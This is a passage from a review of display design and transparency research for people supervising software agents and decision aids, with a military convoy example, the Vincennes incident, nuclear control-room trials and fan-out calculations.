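| Abstract function | Laws and quantities that must balance | Warning time must cover the time needed to react | 33 seconds of warning, 60 needed |
| Generalised function | Processes | Scouting, driving, choosing routes | Scouting reaches only 500 metres |
| Physical function | Equipment and its capabilities | Camera can identify a vehicle at 3,000 metres | Range falls to 500 metres |
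| Physical form | Condition, location and appearance | Lens, trucks, bridges | Lens fogged |

The convoy drives at 15 metres per second. A clear lens gives the officer 3,000 / 15 = 200 seconds of warning of a stationary obstacle, and a fogged lens gives 500 / 15, or about 33. If the officer and the drivers need 60 seconds to agree on a turn and make it, the fogged lens leaves too little time, so the fault at the bottom of the table threatens the goal at the top. An ordinary status screen would show only "camera degraded", perhaps among thirty similar messages.

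The hierarchy also helps the officer find a remedy, even if nobody has written a procedure for fogged lenses. To get 60 seconds of warning from 500 metres, the convoy has to slow down to about 8.3 metres per second. If it has 27 kilometres to go, the rest of the journey will take 54 minutes instead of 30. The extra 24 minutes fit within the 40 allowed if the convoy is on schedule. A display could show warning time and lateness as two bars, each with its limit marked, so the officer can see warning time recover and lateness grow as the convoy slows down.

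Rasmussen distinguished three ways people control a system. Skill-based behaviour is practised and needs little conscious thought, rule-based behaviour follows a known procedure, and knowledge-based behaviour reasons from principles in an unfamiliar situation. Ecological displays are meant to let people rely on perception and familiar rules where they can, which leaves more attention for reasoning about the unfamiliar. In the convoy, people can easily see when a bar drops below its limit, and the links between levels help them reason about what to do next.

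*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) reviews several studies that compared existing displays with ecological redesigns, and reports that operators had better performance scores and times with the redesigns. In one of these studies (Jamieson, 2007), people who used an ecological display for a petrochemical process scored higher and diagnosed faults better than people who used the existing display. These results are encouraging, but the review's summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size. A redesign also changes many things at once, so the hierarchy may not account for all of the improvement.

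The method works best where physical laws govern the work. Woods and colleagues describe a scale from engineered systems to human organisations, whose behaviour models can only partly explain. Distance and speed determine the warning time, but not what the truck driver on the side road intends to do. Woods and colleagues also point out that experts tend to go back to the raw data when data is highly uncertain and the stakes are high, so an ecological display should let them reach it.

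A more important limitation for anyone supervising agents is that the hierarchy above describes the convoy and the road, but not the software. If the sensor agent reports a camera range of 3,000 metres because it has not detected the fog, both bars will look normal. The designer has to treat the agents as part of the system, with their own capabilities and conditions, or the display will repeat their mistakes.

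### When automation chooses what to show

Software that filters, merges or ranks data determines what any display can contain, and like a person, it has to take context into account. Woods and colleagues describe diagnostic programs from the mid-1980s that took live data from many sensors and bogged down immediately because they began a full diagnosis of every change. Engineers had to add a layer that picked out unexpected changes, and unexpected failures to change, before diagnosis. People had previously done this selection for the programs. Moving the selection from the officer to an agent therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, and it may leave the officer unable to check the result.

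The display should show what the automation has left out. Suppose the threat agent tracks 240 vehicles and lists five. A line below the list could read "235 not shown: 190 parked, 41 moving away, 4 unclassified". The officer could read this in a few seconds and see that four vehicles may deserve a look. When the agent merges a radar report and a camera report into one truck, a small "2" beside the symbol would let the officer check whether there are really two trucks. It also helps to show the scores behind a ranking, because if the fifth vehicle scored 0.72 and the sixth 0.71, the cut-off between them means very little. Woods and colleagues note that people searching documents often prefer to sort by date rather than by computed "relevance", because they understand what a date means.

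Merging may have contributed to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the US cruiser Vincennes over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, which killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats, and the captain had less than five minutes to judge an aircraft approaching from a joint military and civilian airfield. His crew reported that it was an F-14 fighter and then that it was descending, but it was an airliner and was climbing. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the ship's sensors had collected accurate data.

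Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, traces the false report that the airliner was descending to a reassigned track number. The Vincennes had tracked the airliner as 4474. The computer then matched this track with one from another ship, USS Sides, and adopted that ship's number, 4131. It reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. This explanation fits the facts well, but *The Vicennes incident*, which re-examines the investigation's data, treats the mix-up as only one possibility. The investigation itself could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the recorded data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, also thought it unlikely that altitude alone had determined the captain's decision.

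The identification as an F-14 had a similar weakness. An operator selected the aircraft on the screen and checked its identification signal, but the area the equipment was checking did not follow the aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand. It probably stayed over the airfield and picked up a signal from a military plane. In both cases, a number or selection on the screen seemed to stay with one aircraft while the system's data came from another. Designers could have shown the new number as "4131 (was 4474)" for a few minutes and drawn the area being checked on the map.

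The chairman recommended that the Navy look at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. He also thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. This is sensible, but it leaves open how the system would identify what was crucial.

### The Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers first studied how experienced officers worked with existing displays. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that in 87% of the relevant exchanges of information, officers assessed a situation by matching it to a familiar pattern, and in another 12% they built a story to explain unfamiliar events. In demanding simulations they mixed up track numbers such as 7003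 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat after new information had arrived.

The researchers built a prototype display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer. They chose to mostly rearrange the data already in the ship's systems rather than filter or heavily process it. One panel plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, with the range of its weapons and of the ship's. Another showed the planned responses on a timeline. A third, for officers who needed to build a story, listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft and the assumptions behind that assessment. For example, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft was armed in order to treat it as a threat, and could then send a friendly aircraft to look. The prototype still ranked aircraft by priority and produced its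 own threat assessments automatically.

Eight expert teams then tested an early version in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with only its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which teams had to deal with many aircraft and ships, often ambiguous, in a short time. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts at the early and middle checks, as judged against an independent group of five experts. The difference had disappeared by the late check, perhaps because the threats were obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The prototype made no difference to how often they warned aircraft or illuminated them with radar.

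Experts observed the officers once a minute, and the officers were looking at the prototype in 66% of these observations. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They talked less about basic sensor data but asked just as often where a track was on the map, because the researchers had not yet linked the prototype to the map. This illustrates why designers highlight the same item on every screen. The next version included an integrated map and an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

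The trial gives fairly good evidence that a better arrangement of existing data can help experts notice threats sooner. It can't show which panel helped, and the teams had the prototype alongside their old displays. It is also less informative about mistaken attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, the kind of error that led to the programme. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such attacks, but the reported results do not include a count of them with and without the panel. That count matters because a display could speed up defence and still lead to more mistaken attacks.

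### Layouts for courses of action

The TADMUS display left most of the decision to the officers. The convoy's action agent proposes what to do, so its designer has to choose how many options to show. Suppose the main road is blocked, the river road has a 20% chance of flooding before the convoy gets through, and the hospital can still accept a delay of up to 40 minutes.

| Option | Delay if the river road stays open | Delay if it floods | Average delay | Chance of exceeding 40 minutes |
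|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 15 minutes | 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 20% |
| Hill road | 32 minutes | 32 minutes | 32 minutes | 0% |
| Wait on the main road | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 100% |

An agent that minimises the average delay will recommend the river road. An officer who sees only that recommendation can approve it in a few seconds, but in doing so accepts a one-in-five chance of failure. A list of the options with their average delays shows that the hill road is nearly as fast, but does not show the risk. A view of the whole decision space shows how each option turns out across the range of possible conditions, which makes it clear that the hill road suits the mission better. It can also show that a slightly worse weather forecast would change the agent's recommendation. If *p* is the chance of flooding, the river road's average delay is 15 + 75*p* minutes, which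 reaches the hill road's average of 32 minutes when *p* is about 23%.

The larger view soon becomes unreadable. Ten routes and five yes-or-no uncertainties give 10 × 2⁵ = 320 outcomes. Designers can summarise them with a Pareto frontier, a technique included in Cha and colleagues' review, which drops any option that another matches or beats on every measure. In the convoy's case it would drop waiting, since the hill road has both a shorter average delay and a lower risk. But every layout depends on the same model. The route agent doesn't account for weak bridges, so even a well-drawn decision space would omit them, as a single recommendation would.

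There is little direct evidence on these layouts. In a flight-planning experiment (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), some airline pilots used a tool that worked out the consequences of routes they sketched, while others used a version that also recommended a route. When the recommended route was poor, pilots who had received the recommendation were more likely to choose it than those who had not. This suggests that an early recommendation can narrow the search for alternatives, even for experienced people.

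Showing more detail can also create more work. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave detailed data on the missiles and missions with only light filtering, and the other showed a graphical summary while a search algorithm narrowed the choices. In preliminary results, military users generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but felt that the summary did not show enough to fully understand the problem. The account reports these opinions but includes no figures on the quality of the assignments. A revised display for IMPACT, a research system for supervising unmanned vehicles, falls between the two, showing plans A and B side by side with a note on uncertainty. Trials in the same line of research vary how much of the agent's reasoning people see, which is separate from how many plans they see.

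For an officer with under a minute, a reasonable compromise would be to show the recommended route, the closest alternative, and the one fact most likely to reverse the choice. All three fit on one line, as in "River road; hill road if flood risk exceeds 23%."

### Cues through touch

When the screen is full, designers can convey information through another sense, such as touch. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone, one at a time. In each trial, up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres per second, from any of eight positions around the car or fourteen positions around, above or below the drone. Participants saw camera views, felt vibrations that indicated where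 each hazard was, or had both. They completed three trials with each of the six combinations of vehicle and display.

Participants filled in two questionnaires after every trial. One gave an awareness score, calculated by adding ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracting ratings of how much attention the situation demanded. The other was the NASA Task Load Index, a standard measure of workload.

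| Vehicle | Cues | Mean awareness score | Mean workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Visual | 21.28 | 4.74 |
| Car | Vibration | 23.69 | 4.64 |
| Car | Both | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone | Visual | 15.98 | 5.44 |
| Drone | Vibration | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone | Both | 21.52 | 5.79 |

Vibration alone and the combination both produced significantly higher awareness scores than the camera views alone, and did not differ significantly from each other. Only the combination produced significantly higher ratings for understanding than the camera views. Workload did not differ significantly between the types of cue, although the study had little statistical power to detect a small increase. Awareness was lower and workload was higher for the drone than for the car.

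Surprisingly, people with the screens switched off rated their awareness higher than people who could see them. One likely reason is that the vest gave them the position of each hazard directly, while the others had to find it in four camera views. The conditions therefore differed in whether software had already picked out the hazards, as well as in whether people relied on touch or sight, so an arrow on the screen might have helped just as much. In the simulation, the software had the position of every hazard. In the field, a hazard that the sensors missed would produce no vibration, and a person with no camera view would have no way to notice it.

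The scores are also people's ratings of their own awareness. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, earlier work linked this questionnaire more to operators' confidence than to the accuracy of their knowledge. Participants reported the number, position and order of the hazards aloud, but the published results do not give the accuracy of those reports. Participants also had no time limit for answering. Before giving the convoy officer a vest, a designer would want to know how often wearers identify the right vehicle under a deadline, and whether they can still do so when several agents send vibrations at once.

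## What experiments on transparent decision aids have found

Researchers who study transparency usually build a decision aid that is sometimes wrong, vary how much information people see about it, and count how often people accept its good advice and refuse its bad advice. These counts directly measure whether a display helps people refuse bad advice, unlike self-ratings of awareness such as those from the wearers of the vibrating vest.

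### The usual experiment

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, used a task that has become common in this research. On each mission, the participant sends one of two unmanned vehicles to a search area. A map shows how long each vehicle would take, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. Percentages show how much each of these factors matters on this mission, and symbols on the map mark conditions, such as rain, that raise or lower the figures. An aid called the Recommender does the same calculations and recommends one vehicle as Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or picks the other vehicle, and then learns which vehicle was the right choice.

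The researchers made the Recommender sometimes overlook a condition or miscalculate its effect. On 20% of missions, the error was large enough to make Plan A the wrong choice. On some others, the Recommender made a small error but still picked the right vehicle, which discouraged participants from refusing Plan A at the first sign of a mistake. The shorter display showed only how the Recommender weighed the three measures. The fuller display also showed which vehicle it considered better on each measure, and a bar chart of how it had reached each score. If the Recommender had overlooked the rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing above the bar, so participants could find the error by comparing the chart with the map.

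Researchers count hits and correct rejections separately because someone who accepts all advice scores perfectly on hits and zero on correct rejections. They then combine the two into measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Response bias (c) is how readily a person accepts advice, whether or not it is right. In these experiments, a negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice.

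If *H* is the share of right advice a person accepts and *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept, then d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and c = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ is zero whenever a person accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate.

In an example with invented figures, the convoy officer judges 100 proposals, 80 of which are right, first without seeing the agent's reasons and then with them.

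| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong proposals refused, out of 20 | 14 | 13 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 87 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.67 | 1.82 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.53 |

With the reasons, the officer makes more correct decisions and has a higher d′, but also accepts one more bad proposal. Most proposals are right, so a small gain in hits outweighs a small loss in correct rejections. The reasons are worth having here unless accepting a bad proposal does more than four times as much harm as refusing a good one. That could easily be true in a convoy, where refusing a good detour causes a delay of some minutes and accepting a bad one may put a truck on a collapsing bridge. The officer's superiors therefore need to know which kind of error became more common, and a report that a display "improved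 accuracy" omits this.

### Mixed teams of unmanned vehicles

In an early experiment of this kind, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people manage several unmanned vehicles with advice from an agent. It was one of several experiments to use the SAT model. Their displays typically start with the agent's basic plan, then add its reasoning, and then its projections.

People in the 2016 experiment used the advice more accurately when they had more information, and their decisions were no slower and their workload no higher. Stowers and colleagues reported similar results in 2020. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which summarises both experiments, also reports that people trusted the agent more and found it more usable. Both experiments gave some participants information about uncertainty in the surroundings, such as the unknown effect of fog on a vehicle's speed,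 and this could also help.

Later results were less consistent. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people who saw more information about the aid were more inclined to agree with it and had lower sensitivity. Contrary to earlier findings, they also rejected less of its wrong advice, which is the most important result for safety.

Researchers don't agree on what each level of the SAT model contains. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, compared displays that various teams had built from the model. They found the same kind of information at different levels in different displays, and sometimes at two levels of one display. A finding that adding level 3 helped may therefore refer to a forecast in one experiment and an uncertainty mark in another. They also point out that Mercado and colleagues found higher trust only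 in certain blocks of the data and reported no measurements of situation awareness. They concluded that it would be premature to treat the model as validated.

Skraaning and colleagues also list experiments by Wright and colleagues in which performance did not rise steadily from one level of transparency to the next. These experiments studied complacency, which means accepting an agent's proposals without much checking. Seeing the agent's reasons made little difference to complacency when people already had complete information about the surroundings. But when the researchers added information that made the situation ambiguous, people decided faster and performed worse. Some of them seem to have stopped trying to resolve the ambiguity and accepted what the agent proposed.

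### What the reviews add

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, screened more than 1,500 papers from three databases and found 17 experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. The oldest was from 2014, and about half were military. The results generally favoured transparency but depended on the task.

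Six experiments asked people to respond to an agent's proposals, as the convoy officer does. Fuller displays helped people both accept good proposals and refuse bad ones in most of the experiments that measured this. None found a change in workload, and the results for response time were mixed. In five other experiments, people supervised an agent and stepped in when needed, and the trend also moderately favoured fuller displays. In the remaining six, people only monitored the agent. These show no clear pattern, partly because monitoring alone gives researchers little performance to measure.

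Only two of the experiments found that showing more information increased workload, although a common worry is that it will overload the supervisor. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the fuller display, which suggests that they were processing more. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of *physical* demand, and the researchers suspected that participants were counting the effort of reading. The rest found no change or a decrease. A display can reduce workload if it saves people from working out what the agent is doing.

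Nine experiments measured situation awareness and found mixed results, which could depend on how it was measured. In one experiment, awareness improved when measured by stopping the simulation and asking participants factual questions, but not when measured by participants' own ratings.

The larger weakness is that 12 of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the work, typically students. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Van de Merwe and colleagues also could not combine the results statistically, because some of the papers gave too little numerical data.

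*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023). The meta-analysis found that greater transparency had a large beneficial effect on the accuracy of people and automation working together, and a medium one on their speed. Greater transparency also raised people's situation awareness and made them depend more on the automation.

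Relying more on an aid is an improvement if people had been ignoring good advice, as they often do. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated ship, where an aid suggested turns to avoid a collision. The aid was right 87% of the time, but participants followed it only 71% of the time, and they passed closer to the other ship when they overruled it. A display that led them to agree more often would have made them safer, but it would be dangerous for people who already accept nearly all of an aid's advice.

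### Licensed operators in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments in which licensed crews operated a full simulation of a nuclear power plant, a very different task from choosing between two vehicles on a screen.

The first two experiments concerned the many small automatic devices in a plant. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) explains what they do. An interlock blocks an action that would be unsafe at that moment. A controller regulates a value such as temperature or pressure, limitations and protections keep values within set bounds, and a program switches a group of components on or off in a fixed order. Operators normally have to infer much of this activity from its effects. The fuller displays showed the activity next to the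 components concerned, and added spoken messages and screens for following controllers and programs in detail.

In the third experiment, one agent ran the whole plant, following the start-up procedure from a cold reactor to 50% power. When it met a problem, it paused so that the operators could deal with it. The fuller version had separate screens that showed the agent's current step, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Without these screens, operators had to work out what the agent was doing from the state of the plant.

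| Experiment | Automation | What the fuller displays added | Effect on the crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual devices | What the devices were doing and what had failed | Better performance and lower workload; no change in situation awareness |
| 2 | Individual devices | The same, plus why it had failed | Better performance, lower workload and higher situation awareness |
| 3 | An agent running the whole plant | The agent's past, present and planned actions, on separate screens | No clear change in goal achievement, workload or situation awareness; fewer deviations detected and fewer checks made |

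According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the better performance in the first two experiments included faster responses to faults, more deviations detected and more goals achieved. The participants in both experiments do this job for a living.

The evidence from the first experiment may be weaker than the table suggests. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002), which appears to be the original report of the first two experiments, found no clear effect on the joint performance of crew and automation in the first and a clear effect in the second. The team had changed the displays between the two, based on what went wrong in the first. The later paper presents both experiments as support for transparency, but it may rely on different measures. Either way, the second experiment provides the stronger evidence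 of the two, and only its displays explained *why* something had failed.

The third experiment is more worrying for anyone who supervises agents, because detection suffered even though the displays contained most of what the previous sections recommend. They showed what the agent was doing and would do next. According to slides by Jamieson that apparently describe the same experiment, collected in Johnsen (2011), *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, operators generally liked the design and found that it gave a good overview and helped them predict the agent.

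Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators didn't have enough attention to monitor the plant and the agent at once, and that eye-catching screens about the agent may have drawn them away from the plant. This would explain why they missed deviations while their overall performance held up. The first two experiments also had separate screens, so these can't be the whole explanation. But those screens described devices that an operator might look up when a component misbehaved, whereas the agent's screens reported everything continuously.

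Complacency would produce the same pattern. The slides report that the displays increased operators' trust in the automation. The agent also did some basic monitoring for deviations, so operators may have checked less themselves because they could see it working smoothly. The published results don't separate this explanation from the one about attention, and both could be true.

The operators also had trouble acting on the information. They were unsure how to proceed when the agent paused, and they wanted more control over it. In Christoffersen and Woods's terms, the agent had become more observable but not more directable.

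The experiment was also hard to interpret. Jamieson and Skraaning call it complicated because it varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty along with transparency. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, and with practice they might have learned when to look at which screen. Another possible explanation, that such a high degree of automation put operators out of the loop, looks less likely. Jamieson and Skraaning searched what appears to be the same experiment for signs of this, picked out 17 probable cases for experts to examine, and concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

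Skraaning and Jamieson recommend caution about extending the principle from devices to agents, which seems right given that the evidence comes from a single experiment. Other work with experts has been more encouraging. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, tested displays that showed 34 ship's navigators the reasoning of an automatic collision-avoidance system. The displays affected situation awareness and task performance but did not change workload. The system's only task was avoiding collisions, so in scope it was closer to the convoy's route agent than to an agent that runs everything.

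### Letting people choose how much to see

If fuller displays take up attention, designers could show them only on request. Tatasciore and colleagues also expected this to work because people look more closely at information they expect to be useful, so someone who asks for the agent's reasoning should read it more carefully than someone who gets it every time.

In their first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions. The computer randomly assigned the shorter or fuller display on 100 of these, and participants chose the display on the other 50. They had six seconds to look over each mission before the advice appeared and up to 24 seconds to decide.

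| Display | Hit rate | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | .88 | −.30 |
| Participant's choice | .91 | −.42 |
| Fuller | .92 | −.48 |

The fuller display raised the rate at which people accepted good advice from .88 to .92. With 40 good recommendations in every 50, that is about one and a half more correct acceptances. Correct rejections were lowest with the fuller display, though the difference could be due to chance, and sensitivity did not change. In this experiment, the extra information mostly made people more inclined to agree in general.

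Letting participants choose what to look at did not improve their sensitivity over either fixed display, and they rated their workload higher, possibly because choosing takes effort.

A second experiment with 88 students removed the preview and gave each display its own block of 50 missions, which made the set-up more like the group's earlier work. Hits again rose with the fuller display but correct rejections did not, and this time people also decided faster. Having a choice still did not improve accuracy.

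People chose the fuller display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, or about 41% overall, although the only extra effort was reading it. Twelve people in the first experiment and 21 in the second never chose it. In an earlier study by another team, people asked for more information on 68% of trials. Those people decided faster than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. Letting people choose how much information to see may therefore save time, even if it does not make them more careful.

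The first experiment also varied the stakes. The screen labelled each mission as low or high risk, and a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost people more of a bonus worth up to 30 Australian dollars. People chose the fuller display on 37% of low-risk missions and 40% of high-risk ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They were no more accurate on high-risk missions. In an earlier experiment with a similar task and the same bonus scheme, however, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when the risk was high. Given these conflicting results, it would be unwise to assume that people check more carefully just because a decision matters. An officer responsible for lives may also behave differently from a student who stands to lose a few dollars.

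Difficulty did affect which display people chose. On a ten-point scale, they had rated the difficulty of the missions for which they chose the fuller display at 5.54, and the others at 3.86. They gave these ratings before they saw the advice, so they were judging how hard the problem looked, not how likely the aid was to be wrong. An officer with the same habit would ask for the threat agent's reasons at a confusing junction with six vehicles, but not on an otherwise empty road where the agent has ranked a school bus as the top threat.

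### Six experiments together

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones that had used the same or a very similar task, because the two weak or null results could mean either that transparency does little or that the experiments missed an effect by chance. Across all six, the fuller display raised hits and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload, and increased trust and usability ratings. It did not raise correct rejections, and it increased the bias towards agreeing.

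The pooled result favours transparency and is better evidence than either new experiment alone. The second experiment fits it fairly well. Its overall test for differences in sensitivity among the three displays narrowly missed significance, but the direct comparison of the fuller and shorter displays in the pooled analysis showed a gain for the fuller one. The first experiment does not fit, perhaps because mixing the two displays at random stopped participants from settling into a way of reading the fuller one.

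The benefit of a fuller display seems to depend on practice. In the first block of the second experiment, people did equally well with every display, but by the last block those with the fuller display had higher sensitivity and decided faster than those with the shorter one. A short trial with newcomers could underestimate how much a display helps people who use it every day. It could also miss how their checking declines over months of good advice, since each of these experiments lasted only about two and a half hours.

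The pooled analysis is also limited because all six experiments used the same task, in which two vehicles are on offer and one is right. A person who spots an error therefore knows the correct answer at once, whereas the convoy officer who notices that the river road has a weak bridge still has to find another road. More experiments of the same kind would not remove this limit.

### Showing how confident the aid is

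Displaying an aid's confidence should in principle help people decide when to check its advice, which they seem to do badly on their own. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment from the same line of research that tested this with 131 students. The Recommender was right on 75% of missions. For about half the participants, it labelled its advice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and their training explained that these meant 90% and 60%.

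As in the pooled analysis, the fuller display increased hits and sensitivity, sped up decisions and left correct rejections unchanged. The confidence labels had no overall effect on any measure. But when the label read "somewhat confident", people refused more wrong advice and more right advice, took longer and found the work harder. When it read "highly confident", they refused less of both, decided faster and found the work easier. The two labels were about equally common, so their effects roughly cancelled out.

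The researchers had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to look for the error in the bar chart. The label should then have been more useful alongside the fuller display, but it was not. People treated it as a reason to be more sceptical in general rather than to check the details.

McGuirl and Sarter had found a clear benefit in 2006, when they gave pilots a running display of an aid's confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft. The results may differ because their aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all such advice, and some pilots reported doing so. In a choice between two vehicles, a person who rejects all advice that is right 60% of the time will be right only 40% of the time. A label can replace checking if the advice it marks is more likely wrong than right. Otherwise, people still have to find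 the errors without help from the label.

Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from confidence estimates in their ship simulation, but such estimates could still help under other conditions. In the 2024 experiment, each label appeared on about half the missions, and a rarer warning might stand out more. People doing several tasks at once may also need a cue about where to look, and other studies that gave participants a second task found that graded alarms helped.

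### Catching errors or agreeing more

The Recommender's bar chart made its errors visible, yet across six experiments people caught no more of them. A likely reason is that checking the advice takes more work than accepting it. A participant can accept Plan A after seeing that its bars are shorter, but checking it requires comparing each bar with the map and redoing the sums. When the advice is right, relying on the chart is a quicker way to choose the right vehicle, but the chart shows the wrong vehicle as the better choice just as clearly when the advice is wrong. Faster decisions fit this explanation, although researchers would need to track participants' eye movements to confirm it.

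One possible remedy is to keep the information but drop the recommendation, so that people have to use what they see. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students. Every student worked both with and without recommendations. Depending on their group, they had no extra information, a chart of final scores, or a chart that also showed how the system had calculated those scores. After each mission, students with a chart had to judge whether its information was accurate.

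Without a recommendation, people were slightly better at this (94% correct against 93%) but chose the right vehicle less often (on 85% of missions against 89%). The extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. This finding is tentative because a direct test found no significant difference between how much the information helped with a recommendation and without one. Still, these results give no sign that removing the recommendation makes people choose better.

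The chart results also show that the form of the information matters more than its quantity. People made correct decisions in an average of 15.7 seconds with the chart that showed the calculation, compared with 19.9 seconds with the one that showed only the final scores. The chart with the calculation was longer, but people using it didn't have to guess where the numbers came from.

As the 93% shows, people could usually tell whether the information was right when the task required them to say. This suggests that people miss errors in a transparent display more because nothing makes them check than because they can't find the errors. However, they had up to a minute per mission, which is longer than in the other experiments, and there was no comparison group that wasn't asked. A convoy system could ask the officer to confirm one specific fact, such as the bridge's load limit, before approving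 a detour, in place of a general "approve".

People also check an aid's advice more closely when they expect errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block how reliable the aid would be. According to the summary in the 2024 paper on confidence, when participants knew that the aid was less reliable, the fuller display helped them reject wrong advice and made them less likely to reject good advice. It did not help them catch the errors of a highly reliable aid. This is a problem because organisations will mostly want to use highly reliable aids. A fuller display also does not seem to make up for a lack of time, since earlier work that Tatasciore and colleagues cite found that it did not offset the loss of accuracy under high time pressure.

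How people come to trust an agent may matter too. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* cites an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based mainly on the swarm's good record made people rely on it more, whereas trust based on seeing how it worked led to more correct rejections. However, van de Merwe and colleagues mention an experiment in which airline pilots checked an agent's diversion plans less when they could see more of its reasoning. Checking less is efficient if the reasoning is sound and the pilots have understood it, but complacent if the reasoning merely looks thorough, and counting checks doesn't reveal which is the case.

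Transparency is most likely to help people catch errors when they have reason to doubt the agent, enough time, and independent information to compare with its reasoning. Without these, they will probably accept more of its advice, good and bad. The threat agent might explain its ranking of the school bus as "large vehicle, closing on the junction, not on the list of friendly traffic". All of this is true of the bus, so the explanation gives an officer more reason to agree. The error is visible only in the drone picture, so the display should show that picture next to the explanation.

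## How the number of agents and the time available limit supervision

An officer who has the drone picture next to the threat agent's explanation still needs a few seconds to look at both. During that time the other three agents keep working, and one may need help. Researchers who study people working with several robots have tried to calculate how many agents one person can supervise acceptably well, a number they call fan-out.

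### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long an agent performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long one intervention takes, including the time to work out what is wrong. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time to measure how autonomous a robot is, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave an equation for the number of robots. Its usual form is:

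fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each agent runs well for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the officer's time. While one agent runs unattended, the officer can help 120 / 20 = 6 others, which makes seven in all. Helping all seven once takes 140 seconds and leaves the officer no spare time.

### Waiting time

Agents also lose time waiting for the person. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, distinguished three reasons for this. The person may be busy thinking about the agent's problem, which already counts as interaction time. The person may be helping another agent, so the request joins a queue. Or the person may not have noticed that the agent needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell added the last two to the formula:

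fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the officer's fan-out drops from 7 to 120 / 40 + 1 = 4. If the convoy then enters a town where events come twice as fast, neglect time may halve to 60 seconds, which would reduce fan-out to 2.5. The officer could then supervise only two of the convoy's four agents.

The waiting term is a rough correction because queues grow with the number of agents, so a waiting time measured with four agents will underestimate the wait with seven. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

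In a test of the idea, 12 people, most of them officers or cadets, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Depending on their group, they had a text table of the schedule, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or automation that armed and fired the weapons unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds. Each person completed one session with seven events that required replanning and another with 13.

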